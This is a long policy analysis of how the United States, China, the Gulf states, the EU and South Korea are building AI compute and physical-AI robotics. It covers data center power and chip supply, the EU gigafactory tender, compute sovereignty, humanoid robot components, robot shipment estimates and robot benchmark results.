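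President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but it is a private project, and the companies change it as they see fit. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease covers more power than the seven sites together, but so far it has only been announced.

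Another American subsidy for data centers would do little, because transmission lines, turbines and local consent are scarcer than money. If the federal government wants more compute at home, it would do better to pay for transmission and protect households from higher electricity bills, since voters who are angry about their bills elect officials who refuse permits.

### China has the power and lacks the chips

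China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity, but the grid still has room for far more data centers than China can fill with chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would need less than 2 gigawatts of IT power if installed at sites as efficient as its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

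Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, or 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Abilene has 1,237 per megawatt, so Horinger uses 2.6 times as much power for the same computing capacity. The gap should widen by early 2028, when Epoch AI expects about 400 per megawatt at Horinger and about 2,000 at the Abu Dhabi campus, which will have newer Nvidia chips.

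Cheap power offsets part of the cost of Huawei chips' higher electricity use. Since 2022 the national "East Data, West Computing" program has steered data centers to inland regions with spare electricity, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. Press reports in November 2025 said that local governments there were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. At half price, a site that needs 2.6 times as much power per operation pays 1.3 times as much for electricity as a site using foreign chips at full price. This removes most of the extra electricity cost of using Huawei chips, and the subsidy is fairly cheap because electricity is a small part of the total cost.

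State guidance has also produced waste. Local governments and companies rushed to build data centers in 2023 and 2024, often far from users and with an unsuitable mix of chips, and in 2025 officials were trying to sell the idle capacity. Private AI companies now make more of the large decisions. DeepSeek, which developed some of the best-known Chinese open-weight models, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). It plans to use them to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them.

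That order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, yet it would provide only about 82,000 H100-equivalents, 8% of Abilene's total. The full site is to draw about 1 gigawatt and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*), but the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can deliver, so more power plants would not speed it up. China would be sensible to keep investing in memory and chipmaking equipment, and to use its power surplus to run inefficient chips in the meantime.

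### The Gulf campuses

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have energy, land and state money, and their governments can approve a site without the local fights that slow American projects. State-backed companies build the data centers, so the distinction between public and private spending, which matters in South Korea, hardly exists there. The Gulf states lack chips, which require American licenses, and lately they have also lacked safety.

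The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, has a target capacity of 5 gigawatts, and Stargate would use 1 gigawatt of that. At full size, the campus could consume power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). In December 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna said that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). They were not yet serving OpenAI. Khazna is also preparing to hand over a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman (MEED, *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres*, 2026).

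The rest of the campus may look different from the original plan. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report from September that the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some underground and with air defenses around them. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Smaller sites lose some of the savings of building on one large campus, and each needs its own power connection.

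American export licenses will probably determine how fast Stargate UAE grows, even if the war does not. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reported agreements under which G42 or Oracle could acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A gigawatt of IT power would take 490,000 chips of the kind used at Abilene, or nearly five years' supply. It would take fewer newer chips, since each uses more power, but Epoch AI's projection of a full gigawatt by January 2028 still seems to require either more licenses or a faster start. However much it spends, the UAE therefore has good reason to stay close to Washington.

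Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At $38 billion a gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, or 1% of the plan.

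## The European Union and the value of domestic compute

The European Union has almost the opposite strengths to the Gulf states. Its electricity is expensive and slow to obtain, but it has ASML, whose EUV machines every maker of the most advanced chips needs. Its position is otherwise weak. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the EU's share of world chip production below 10%, with strengths in power electronics, sensors and microcontrollers. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to a European Commission report cited in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

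### Why the first Chips Act fell short

The EU's first Chips Act, in force since September 2023, set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. It made it easier for national governments to subsidize new kinds of fabs and put some EU money into research. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, cited a Commission forecast that the EU's share would reach only 11.7% by 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022. The auditors noted that the Commission controlled about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the €86 billion of investment it expected by 2030. By comparison, the world's largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for three years.

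The sales needed to meet the target also rise as the world market grows. World chip revenue was $796 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, according to industry figures cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service. European chipmakers would have to raise their sales by 90% in one year just to keep their share. Much of the growth comes from accelerators and high-bandwidth memory, which European companies hardly make, so the EU's share could fall even if every European fab expanded.

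The act's biggest project, a pair of Intel fabs in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, was never built. Intel planned to spend €30 billion on them, and the German government promised €9.9 billion in aid. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and canceled it in July 2025, while it was slowing its Ohio project for lack of customers. The largest project still under way is a plant in Dresden, which TSMC owns with three European chip companies. It will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry. These chips could protect German carmakers in a shortage, but they won't be used to build AI accelerators.

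The European Parliamentary Research Service says the new proposal tries to correct the old act's focus on building very large fabs, which left too little for advanced design, packaging, materials and industrial demand. The old act did produce five pilot lines, where companies can try out new processes, and a shared platform for chip designers.

### The proposals of June 2026

On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0. It keeps the old structure of research, security of supply and crisis response, but gives more weight to AI chips and to demand for European ones. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) also lists faster permits, closer work with trusted partner countries and an excellence label for chip regions. Helping fabs find customers addresses Intel's problem more directly than a bigger grant would, but a label for regions will not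 bring in orders.

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on the same day. It aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years, partly by simplifying the conditions for building. That requires growth of 17 to 25% a year. The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, although part of that comes from chips that do more computation per megawatt.

The act would also change how governments buy cloud services. Public bodies would assess the risks of the services they use, and a common EU framework would grade services on four assurance levels, based on how well they are protected from foreign control. Providers in sensitive sectors would have to meet sovereignty requirements.

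Critics disagree about how much this would change. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that no American provider could legally meet the standards, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. Peters (2026), writing for an American technology lobby, calls the proposal discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Open Future, a European think tank, expects the proposal to preserve the status quo in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). It objects, among other things, that the rules depend on whether a service contributes to "the preservation of public order", which leaves out much of what public bodies do. Both sides could be right, because a standard that shuts out American companies changes little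 if few purchases have to meet it.

Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on each text. On November 18, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the cloud act as a proposal. A week earlier, members of the Parliament were pressing to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign cloud companies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, both proposals would apply from January 2028.

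### Seven AI gigafactories

The EU is further along with its plan for data centers. On July 30, 2026, the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centers large enough to train and run very large models. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, runs the competition, and its *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the terms.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
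| Number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size when opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Countries offering to host | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
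| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

The EU's contributions total €5 billion, and the participating countries must at least match them. That makes at least €10 billion of public money, which the Commission hopes will draw €20 billion from private investors.

Only the first phase is firm, and the EU's share of it is €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still negotiating. Even with the matching national money, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, or 7% of the advertised €30 billion. On November 5, EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites two more months so that countries could finish their budget procedures and submit commitments (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders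 to create several AI Gigafactories* expected the winners in early 2027. The winners would have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites.

Governments promise to buy computing time, which they pay for over five years once a site is running. They do not pay for construction, so private investors have to raise the money for the building and the chips. The promised purchases make this easier because lenders can see that some of the future income is safe.

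The EU also cannot contribute more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the full €5 billion, the seven operators would need to buy €29.4 billion of equipment, which would leave almost nothing for buildings in the €30 billion budget. If equipment makes up about 70% of the total cost, as it does at the costs per gigawatt in the previous section, the sites would have to cost about €41 billion together. If they cost €30 billion, the EU and the member states would together contribute about €7 billion.

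### What the budget buys

The announcement and the tender describe the sites differently. ABC News and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) both report that each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. Seven sites would then need 700,000 chips, and €30 billion would provide about €43,000 ($49,000) for each. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia B300 costs about $40,000, which would leave $9,000 per chip for servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. At Abilene's ratios, the chip and everything else would cost about $78,000 in total, so the budget would fall short by more than a third.

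The tender resolves this by counting in H100-equivalents and requiring only 75,000 of them at the medium sites. Its conversion table counts one of Nvidia's current GB300 chips as 4.55 H100s and one of its new Vera Rubin chips as 7.26. A site could reach the 100,000 minimum with about 22,000 GB300s or 14,000 Vera Rubin chips. EuroHPC's formula rates new chips higher relative to the H100 than Epoch AI's does, partly because it gives 22.5% of the weight to 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 gets no credit. On Epoch AI's count, the 22,000 GB300s would equal only about 56,000 H100s.

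The budget is generous by this measure. EuroHPC estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion. At $78,000 per accelerator, €4.5 billion pays for about 66,000 GB300s, three times the minimum for a large site. The French consortium AION is aiming for 288,000 H100-equivalents on 200 megawatts, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. That is close to what €4.5 billion should buy by the tender's method of counting.

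If all seven sites were built at that size, they would have some 460,000 accelerators, compared with about 400,000 at Abilene. If every site stopped at the minimum, the total would be about 132,000, a third of Abilene's. Either way, the EU's program would have less than 1% of the world's compute by 2029, even if the world's stock only doubled each year.

### Where the machines stand, who runs them and who made the chips

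Compute sovereignty is the degree to which a state, rather than a foreign company or government, controls how the compute it relies on is used. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu divide it into three levels. The first is whether the machines are in the country, where its courts and police can reach them. The second is the nationality of the company that runs them, since its home government can give it orders. The third is the nationality of the company that made the accelerators, because that determines whose export controls apply to future deliveries.

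| How Europeans get the compute | Location | Operator | Accelerators | What the US government could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactory with a European operator and Nvidia chips | EU | European | American | Stop new chips, parts and software updates |
| Part of a gigafactory leased to an American cloud company | EU | American for that part | American | Also stop the service or demand data |
| American cloud company's own data center in Frankfurt | EU | American | American | The same |
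| AI service run from the United States | US | American | American | Stop everything at once |

The tender's rules cover location thoroughly and the operator to a large extent. Each site must be in the EU, and its operating data must stay there under EU law. Europeans must control the company that leads each project, and that company's own qualified staff must do the critical work inside the EU. Bidders should have European cloud and AI software running within four years of opening.

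Bidders are encouraged, but not required, to consider European accelerator designs. Europe has no competitive accelerator, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure that bidders can get chips (Quartz (2026)). This dependence carries the risk that the US could restrict supply. The abandoned US Diffusion Rule would have put 17 of the EU's 27 members under national chip quotas, including the Czech Republic, Greece, Poland and Portugal, which now offer to host gigafactories.

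The tender also leaves a gap at the second level. Under its terms, "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, can be a gigafactory's main customers, and the services they sell from it may not have to meet the sovereignty conditions. A European company could thus own a site in Poland while an American one used most of it to serve its own customers. The operator must screen every user, including the American company's customers, and a public body must approve access deals with foreign companies that raise security concerns. But the American company would still have to follow orders from its own government.

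Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this is hard to avoid, because the companies with enough demand to fill such a site are largely the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had warned in March that Europe could spend billions on "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome". Bidders have little reason to resist, because strategic autonomy is part of a criterion worth at most 12% of a bid's quality score, while financial feasibility is worth 40%.

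### Own or rent?

*Datacenter Delusions*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, gives the best reason for domestic compute. A country can store gas for winter but can't store AI output, so if a foreign supplier stops, hospitals or grid operators that depend on it lose the service the same day, before a government can respond. Europeans saw a small example of this in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom Washington had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

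Leicht still doubts that most countries should try to run all their AI at home. Building domestically costs more, the hardware needs constant replacement, and governments may have to subsidize customers or force them to use domestic compute. The country still has to import new chips and models, so he considers the gain in sovereignty marginal.

Domestic data centers seem to offer some protection against an export cutoff even when their chips are imported, because the chips keep working after the exporter stops selling them. A country that replaces a fifth of its accelerators each year would still have 80% of them a year after a cutoff and 40% after three years, giving it time to negotiate or find another supplier. A country that rents compute from abroad would lose access on the first day. Domestic data centers also need models, and an American company could withdraw a closed one. A European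 operator could then use open-weight models, although the best of those are Chinese.

The extra cost of power is bearable. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited by ABC News. Power at American prices is about a tenth of a data center's yearly cost, so paying two or three times as much adds 10 to 20% to the total. Replacing equipment is a bigger problem. A €4.5 billion site would have about €3.2 billion of computing equipment, and replacing it every five years would cost €640 million a year. The public contracts last six and a half years at most, and nobody has promised money for a second set of chips.

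Demand is the weakest part of the plan. The governments' purchases could cover around a third of the equipment cost, and the operator has to sell the remaining computing time in competition with American clouds and Gulf data centers that have cheaper power and larger sites. A preliminary call drew 76 proposals in 16 countries, but they came from companies that want to build gigafactories and are little evidence of who would use them. Open Future notes that European data center operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster.

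Leicht thinks that a government should first decide what its compute is for, because the amount of compute, the chips and the security it needs depend on whether it wants to run a few sensitive services, run all of the country's AI, train specialized models or train leading ones. He worries that most projects, which he put at 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, serve none of these aims well. The gigafactories fit this description. Stan reports that the EU wants them to train leading models, but a large one built to the minimum size would have about 22,000 GB300s, a small fraction of what American companies use at a single site.

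The EU's planned computing sites make much more sense for services that Europe could not do without, such as medical records, power grids and some defense work. Public bodies would be the natural customers, and France has already promised to buy €100 million of computing time for its administration, hospitals and researchers, according to Agence Europe. This work probably doesn't need seven sites at full size. The EU could open the smaller first phase and fill it with sensitive work before expanding. The tender ties the second phase mainly to the next EU budget and to whether operators have met their obligations. The Commission would be wise to add a test of how much computing time European customers have bought.

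### ASML as leverage

Some Europeans would rather use ASML as leverage than build gigafactories. If the United States cut Europe off from chips or cloud services, the EU could stop ASML from supplying TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which make chips for American companies, and SK Hynix and Micron, which use its EUV machines to make memory. This threat would cost nothing until Europe carried it out, whereas a gigafactory costs billions even if no crisis comes.

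An American order to cut off cloud services could take effect within hours, while a halt to ASML's shipments would at first only keep TSMC from adding capacity. European hospitals and companies would therefore be under pressure long before Nvidia's customers were. Washington could also hold back the California-made light source, which would stop production of the machines Europe was threatening to withhold.

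Europe would also find it hard to agree to act. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licenses and has already limited its sales to China under American pressure. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows it to restrict exports in response to economic coercion, but a qualified majority of national governments must first agree that coercion has occurred. The Netherlands would lose the sales and face most of the retaliation, while all 27 members would benefit. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from the Chinese plant where Nexperia packages most of its chips. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

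ASML is more useful for bargaining in calm times. SK obtained priority for Nvidia's newest accelerators while Nvidia needed its memory. Europe could ask for something similar, such as firm delivery dates for the gigafactories' chips, in return for reliable supplies of EUV machines and continued cooperation on China. So far Europe has bargained badly. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, more than the whole gigafactory program would cost, and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports.

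## Robotics: parts, factories and national plans

South Korea's Three Mega Projects cover chips, data centers and robots, which the government presents as one system. According to Caixin Global, President Lee Jae Myung wants AI data centers to use factory data and the results to be applied in manufacturing and robotics. Companies would train models on the data, install them in robots, and collect more data as the robots work. If this works, a country with many factories has a source of training data that a country with only data centers lacks, which strengthens the case for funding all three kinds of hardware.

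Most robots in use today are not part of such a loop. The arm that welds a car body repeats movements that an engineer programmed, and its records would be of little use for training a model to do any other job. A physical AI robot would instead use a trained model to choose its movements. Governments expect the most from humanoids, because workplaces are designed for people and a robot of similar shape could in principle work in them without the need to rebuild them.

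### What goes into a humanoid

Actuators, the units that drive the joints, are the most expensive part of a humanoid. A typical one contains an electric motor, a reducer, and sensors for position and force. A motor small enough for an elbow spins fast but weakly, so the reducer, a compact set of gears, trades speed for turning force, or torque:

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

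If a motor produces 1 newton-meter of torque at 3,000 revolutions a minute, a 100-to-1 reducer that loses a fifth of the torque gives the joint 80 newton-meters at 30 revolutions a minute. The joint can then hold about 16 kilograms half a meter away from it, including the arm's own weight. Some designers use a roller screw in knees and other heavily loaded joints, which turns the motor's rotation into a straight push.

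The cost shares in the table are rough ranges from industry breakdowns published in 2025. They vary a lot between designs, partly because a five-fingered hand needs many extra motors.

| Part | Leading makers | Share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco (Japan); Leaderdrive (China) | Actuators: 40–60% together |
| Roller screws | Rollvis (Switzerland); Schaeffler (Germany); several Chinese firms | Included above |
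| Motors | Kollmorgen (US); maxon (Switzerland); Inovance (China) | Included above |
| Magnets in the motors | JL Mag, Zhong Ke San Huan (China); Shin-Etsu, Proterial (Japan) | Included above |
| Cameras, lidar, force and touch sensors | Sony (Japan); ATI (US); Hesai, RoboSense (China) | 10–20% |
| Onboard computer | Nvidia (US); Horizon Robotics (China) | 10–15% |
| Battery | CATL, EVE Energy (China); LG Energy Solution (South Korea) | 5–10% |
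| Control model | Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence, Nvidia (US-owned); Spirit AI, AgiBot (China) | Software, not counted |

Almost every part has a supplier outside China, but usually a more expensive one. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Chinese humanoid makers buy more than 90% of their key parts in China, according to Chinese state media coverage reposted in China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). The onboard computer is a common exception, since many Chinese humanoids use Nvidia's Jetson modules.

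Magnets account for a small part of a robot's cost but are much harder to replace than that share suggests. A stronger magnet lets a smaller motor produce the same torque, which matters because every joint has to carry the weight of the joints beyond it. The strongest magnets combine neodymium, iron and boron, and makers add dysprosium or terbium so that they keep their strength when the motor gets hot. China makes nearly all of these magnets and requires export licenses for those containing dysprosium or terbium. In April 2025, when the licensing began, Elon Musk told investors that it had affected production of Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons.

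This hold may be easier to break for robots than for cars. Estimates of the magnets in one humanoid range from about 2 to 4 kilograms. At 3.5 kilograms each, the 750,000 humanoids that IDC expects companies to ship in 2030 would need some 2,600 tons, around 1% of current world output. MP Materials, an American miner part-owned by the Defense Department, designed its first magnet plant to make about 1,000 tons a year, enough for some 285,000 humanoids. But carmakers and arms manufacturers already buy large quantities of the same magnets and would compete for that supply.

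The control model is the newest part. Most control models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A simpler program then corrects the joints hundreds of times a second. In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Spirit AI said its model was the first from China to top the RoboArena ranking of control models (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). A lead in this field can be very short. Nine of the ten best systems in an index run by the robot-testing company Playground came out within three months (Playground, 2026, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*).

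### Where the industrial robots are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed about 600,000 that year, and the federation expects annual installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
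|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

China installed nine times as many robots as the United States. China has under a third of the world's manufacturing, so the size of its manufacturing sector alone doesn't explain the gap. Based on Germany's 41% share of the total, the European Union installed about 60,000 robots. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) notes that this was 11% fewer than the year before.

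Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) presents this as an expanding presence, but their market share fell from 57% to 55% because foreign suppliers' installations grew faster (27%) than theirs (15%). Electronics makers installed the most robots in China (96,400), followed by carmakers (78,900), whose purchases rose 38%.

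South Korea's market is small in absolute terms and has stayed near 31,000 robots a year since 2019. But in 2023 the country had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest density in the world. Korean firms therefore know a great deal about fitting robots into production, which is a different skill from building robots that learn.

### How many humanoids, and what they do

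Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robots. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three estimates for the first half of 2026. IDC later published a fourth (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The highest estimate comes from an official Chinese industry group, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

| Who counted | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Whose robots |
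|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | All makers |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | All makers |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | All makers |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Chinese humanoid industry group | Over 40,000 | Chinese makers |

In the lowest count, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 8,400 and 5,900 humanoid robots, and all other makers worldwide shipped about 4,800, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). If the figures for AgiBot and Unitree are right, other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 25,000 to reach the highest count. It seems more likely that the industry group includes machines that the other counts leave out, such as small or wheeled models. 廖 points out that the group did not disclose how it counted.

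Differences between building, shipping and selling matter less. Unitree's listing prospectus says that in 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215.

How buyers use the robots is a better guide to the industry's progress. According to TechNode, "industrial and commercial" uses made up over 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, but that category includes both factory work and entertainment. Among AgiBot's deployments, Gasgoo lists more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park, 100 shop guides in ASDA supermarkets, and robots that inspect tablets on a production line at Longcheer's Nanchang factory. Only the Longcheer robots are used in manufacturing. Unitree earned nearly three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from research and education, and about a tenth from industrial uses. Rental firms have also bought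 humanoids to hire out for shop openings and parties.

UBTECH, another Chinese maker, is closer to putting its robots to work in factories. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan including services, or roughly $114,000 each, and teams of its robots have sorted and assembled parts on trial production lines. Some of its orders come from "embodied-intelligence data centres", where people steer robots to record training data. Local governments pay for many of these centers, so those sales are evidence that officials believe collecting this data will improve the robots, but not that the robots already do enough useful work to justify their price.

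### Two tests of what robots can do

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the American robot company Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, a job called kitting. The Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow, and the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

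凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. A small sample can mislead, since 24 successes in 25 tries would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counts as one attempt. If it refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, only about two thirds of the containers would have all ten right.

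Whether humanoids save money depends on how fast they work. The start-up Figure said in 2025 that its robots had loaded over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours during a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 an hour. If a robot costs $8 an hour to own and maintain, and one $30-an-hour worker looks after four of them, each part would cost about 22 cents, compared with 15 cents for a worker at the same wage who loads 200 an hour. With one worker for every twenty robots, the robots' cost per part would fall to 13 cents. Reliability therefore affects cost mainly by changing how many people have to stand by.

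Gemini Robotics 2.5 was much less reliable on some other jobs. In Google's laboratory tests, it closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took a cup off a hook and set it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model never managed the lid or the sweeping, so progress is fast.

The other test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave nine general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable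 5.2 with 43.

Success varied sharply by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and like every other model it always walked to its goal. In the other six tasks it succeeded 21 times out of 60. All nine models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth and dishes are harder to grip than piano keys are to press, and factory work includes many tasks of both kinds.

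A simulator also leaves out worn gears, dirty cameras and people walking past. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that poor image quality lowered every language model's score on RoboColiseum, another simulated test. The Mercedes trial took place in a real factory but covered only one job. Neither experiment shows that a humanoid can work a full shift at a human worker's pace, or switch to an unfamiliar job and do it reliably.

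### Which parts of the loop work

The step from data center to robot has the best evidence. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training considerably improved the model's performance, and that little of that performance was lost when the robot moved to the real Mercedes line, according to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). He sells the robot, but the 96% success rate is at least consistent with his account. Google also uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyze failed attempts, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

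Running factories does not by itself produce the data needed to train robots. A control model needs recordings that match what a robot saw with how it moved and whether it succeeded. Ordinary factory records, such as machine temperatures and defect counts, lack this information, so companies have had to make the recordings on purpose. The start-up Generalist had collected 270,000 hours of them by November 2025. Working robots could add far more. South Korea's planned 1,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, would record 4 million hours annually. But a robot that picks up the same brackets all year adds little useful data after the first few weeks, so the variety of jobs matters more than the hours.

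Nobody has yet shown that data from one country's factories gives its companies a lead in robotics generally, and recent results raise doubts that it does. General language models, which learned mostly from text, images and code, now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. The index measures a system's odds of beating an older robot model. The leader's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. If that continues, access to the best general model may matter more to a robot maker than access to factories. Playground projects that within a year the top system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, at about $12 per task. That would still be expensive compared with a worker paid $30 an hour, who costs $2.50 for a five-minute task.

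There is also evidence that robot data is valuable. On RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat the specialized systems at following instructions and judging spatial relationships, but all four trailed a dedicated control model, Paimon, at handling objects. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the testers told it to use the handles. Similarly, in Anthropic's research, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. A robot industry could well end up using general models for planning and specialized models for moving the hands, in which case factory data would be valuable for the specialized models.

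The value of factory recordings may still go to another country. Mercedes, a German carmaker, owns the brackets at Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, but American companies own the robot and both models. Unless a contract prevents it, Google can use what is learned on a European production line to improve a model that it then offers to Mercedes' competitors. A government that wants its factories to feed a domestic robot industry has to care about who owns the recordings, and subsidizing robots doesn't determine that.

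### China and South Korea

China's government has backed humanoids as an industry since 2023, when its industry ministry called for mass production by 2025. "Embodied AI", roughly the Chinese term for physical AI, first appeared in the premier's annual work report in March 2025. That month, the state planning agency named it as a target for a venture fund meant to draw in about 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) over twenty years. The 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan directs AI research toward physical uses, according to the robotics federation's president, Jane Heffner, quoted by Xinhua.

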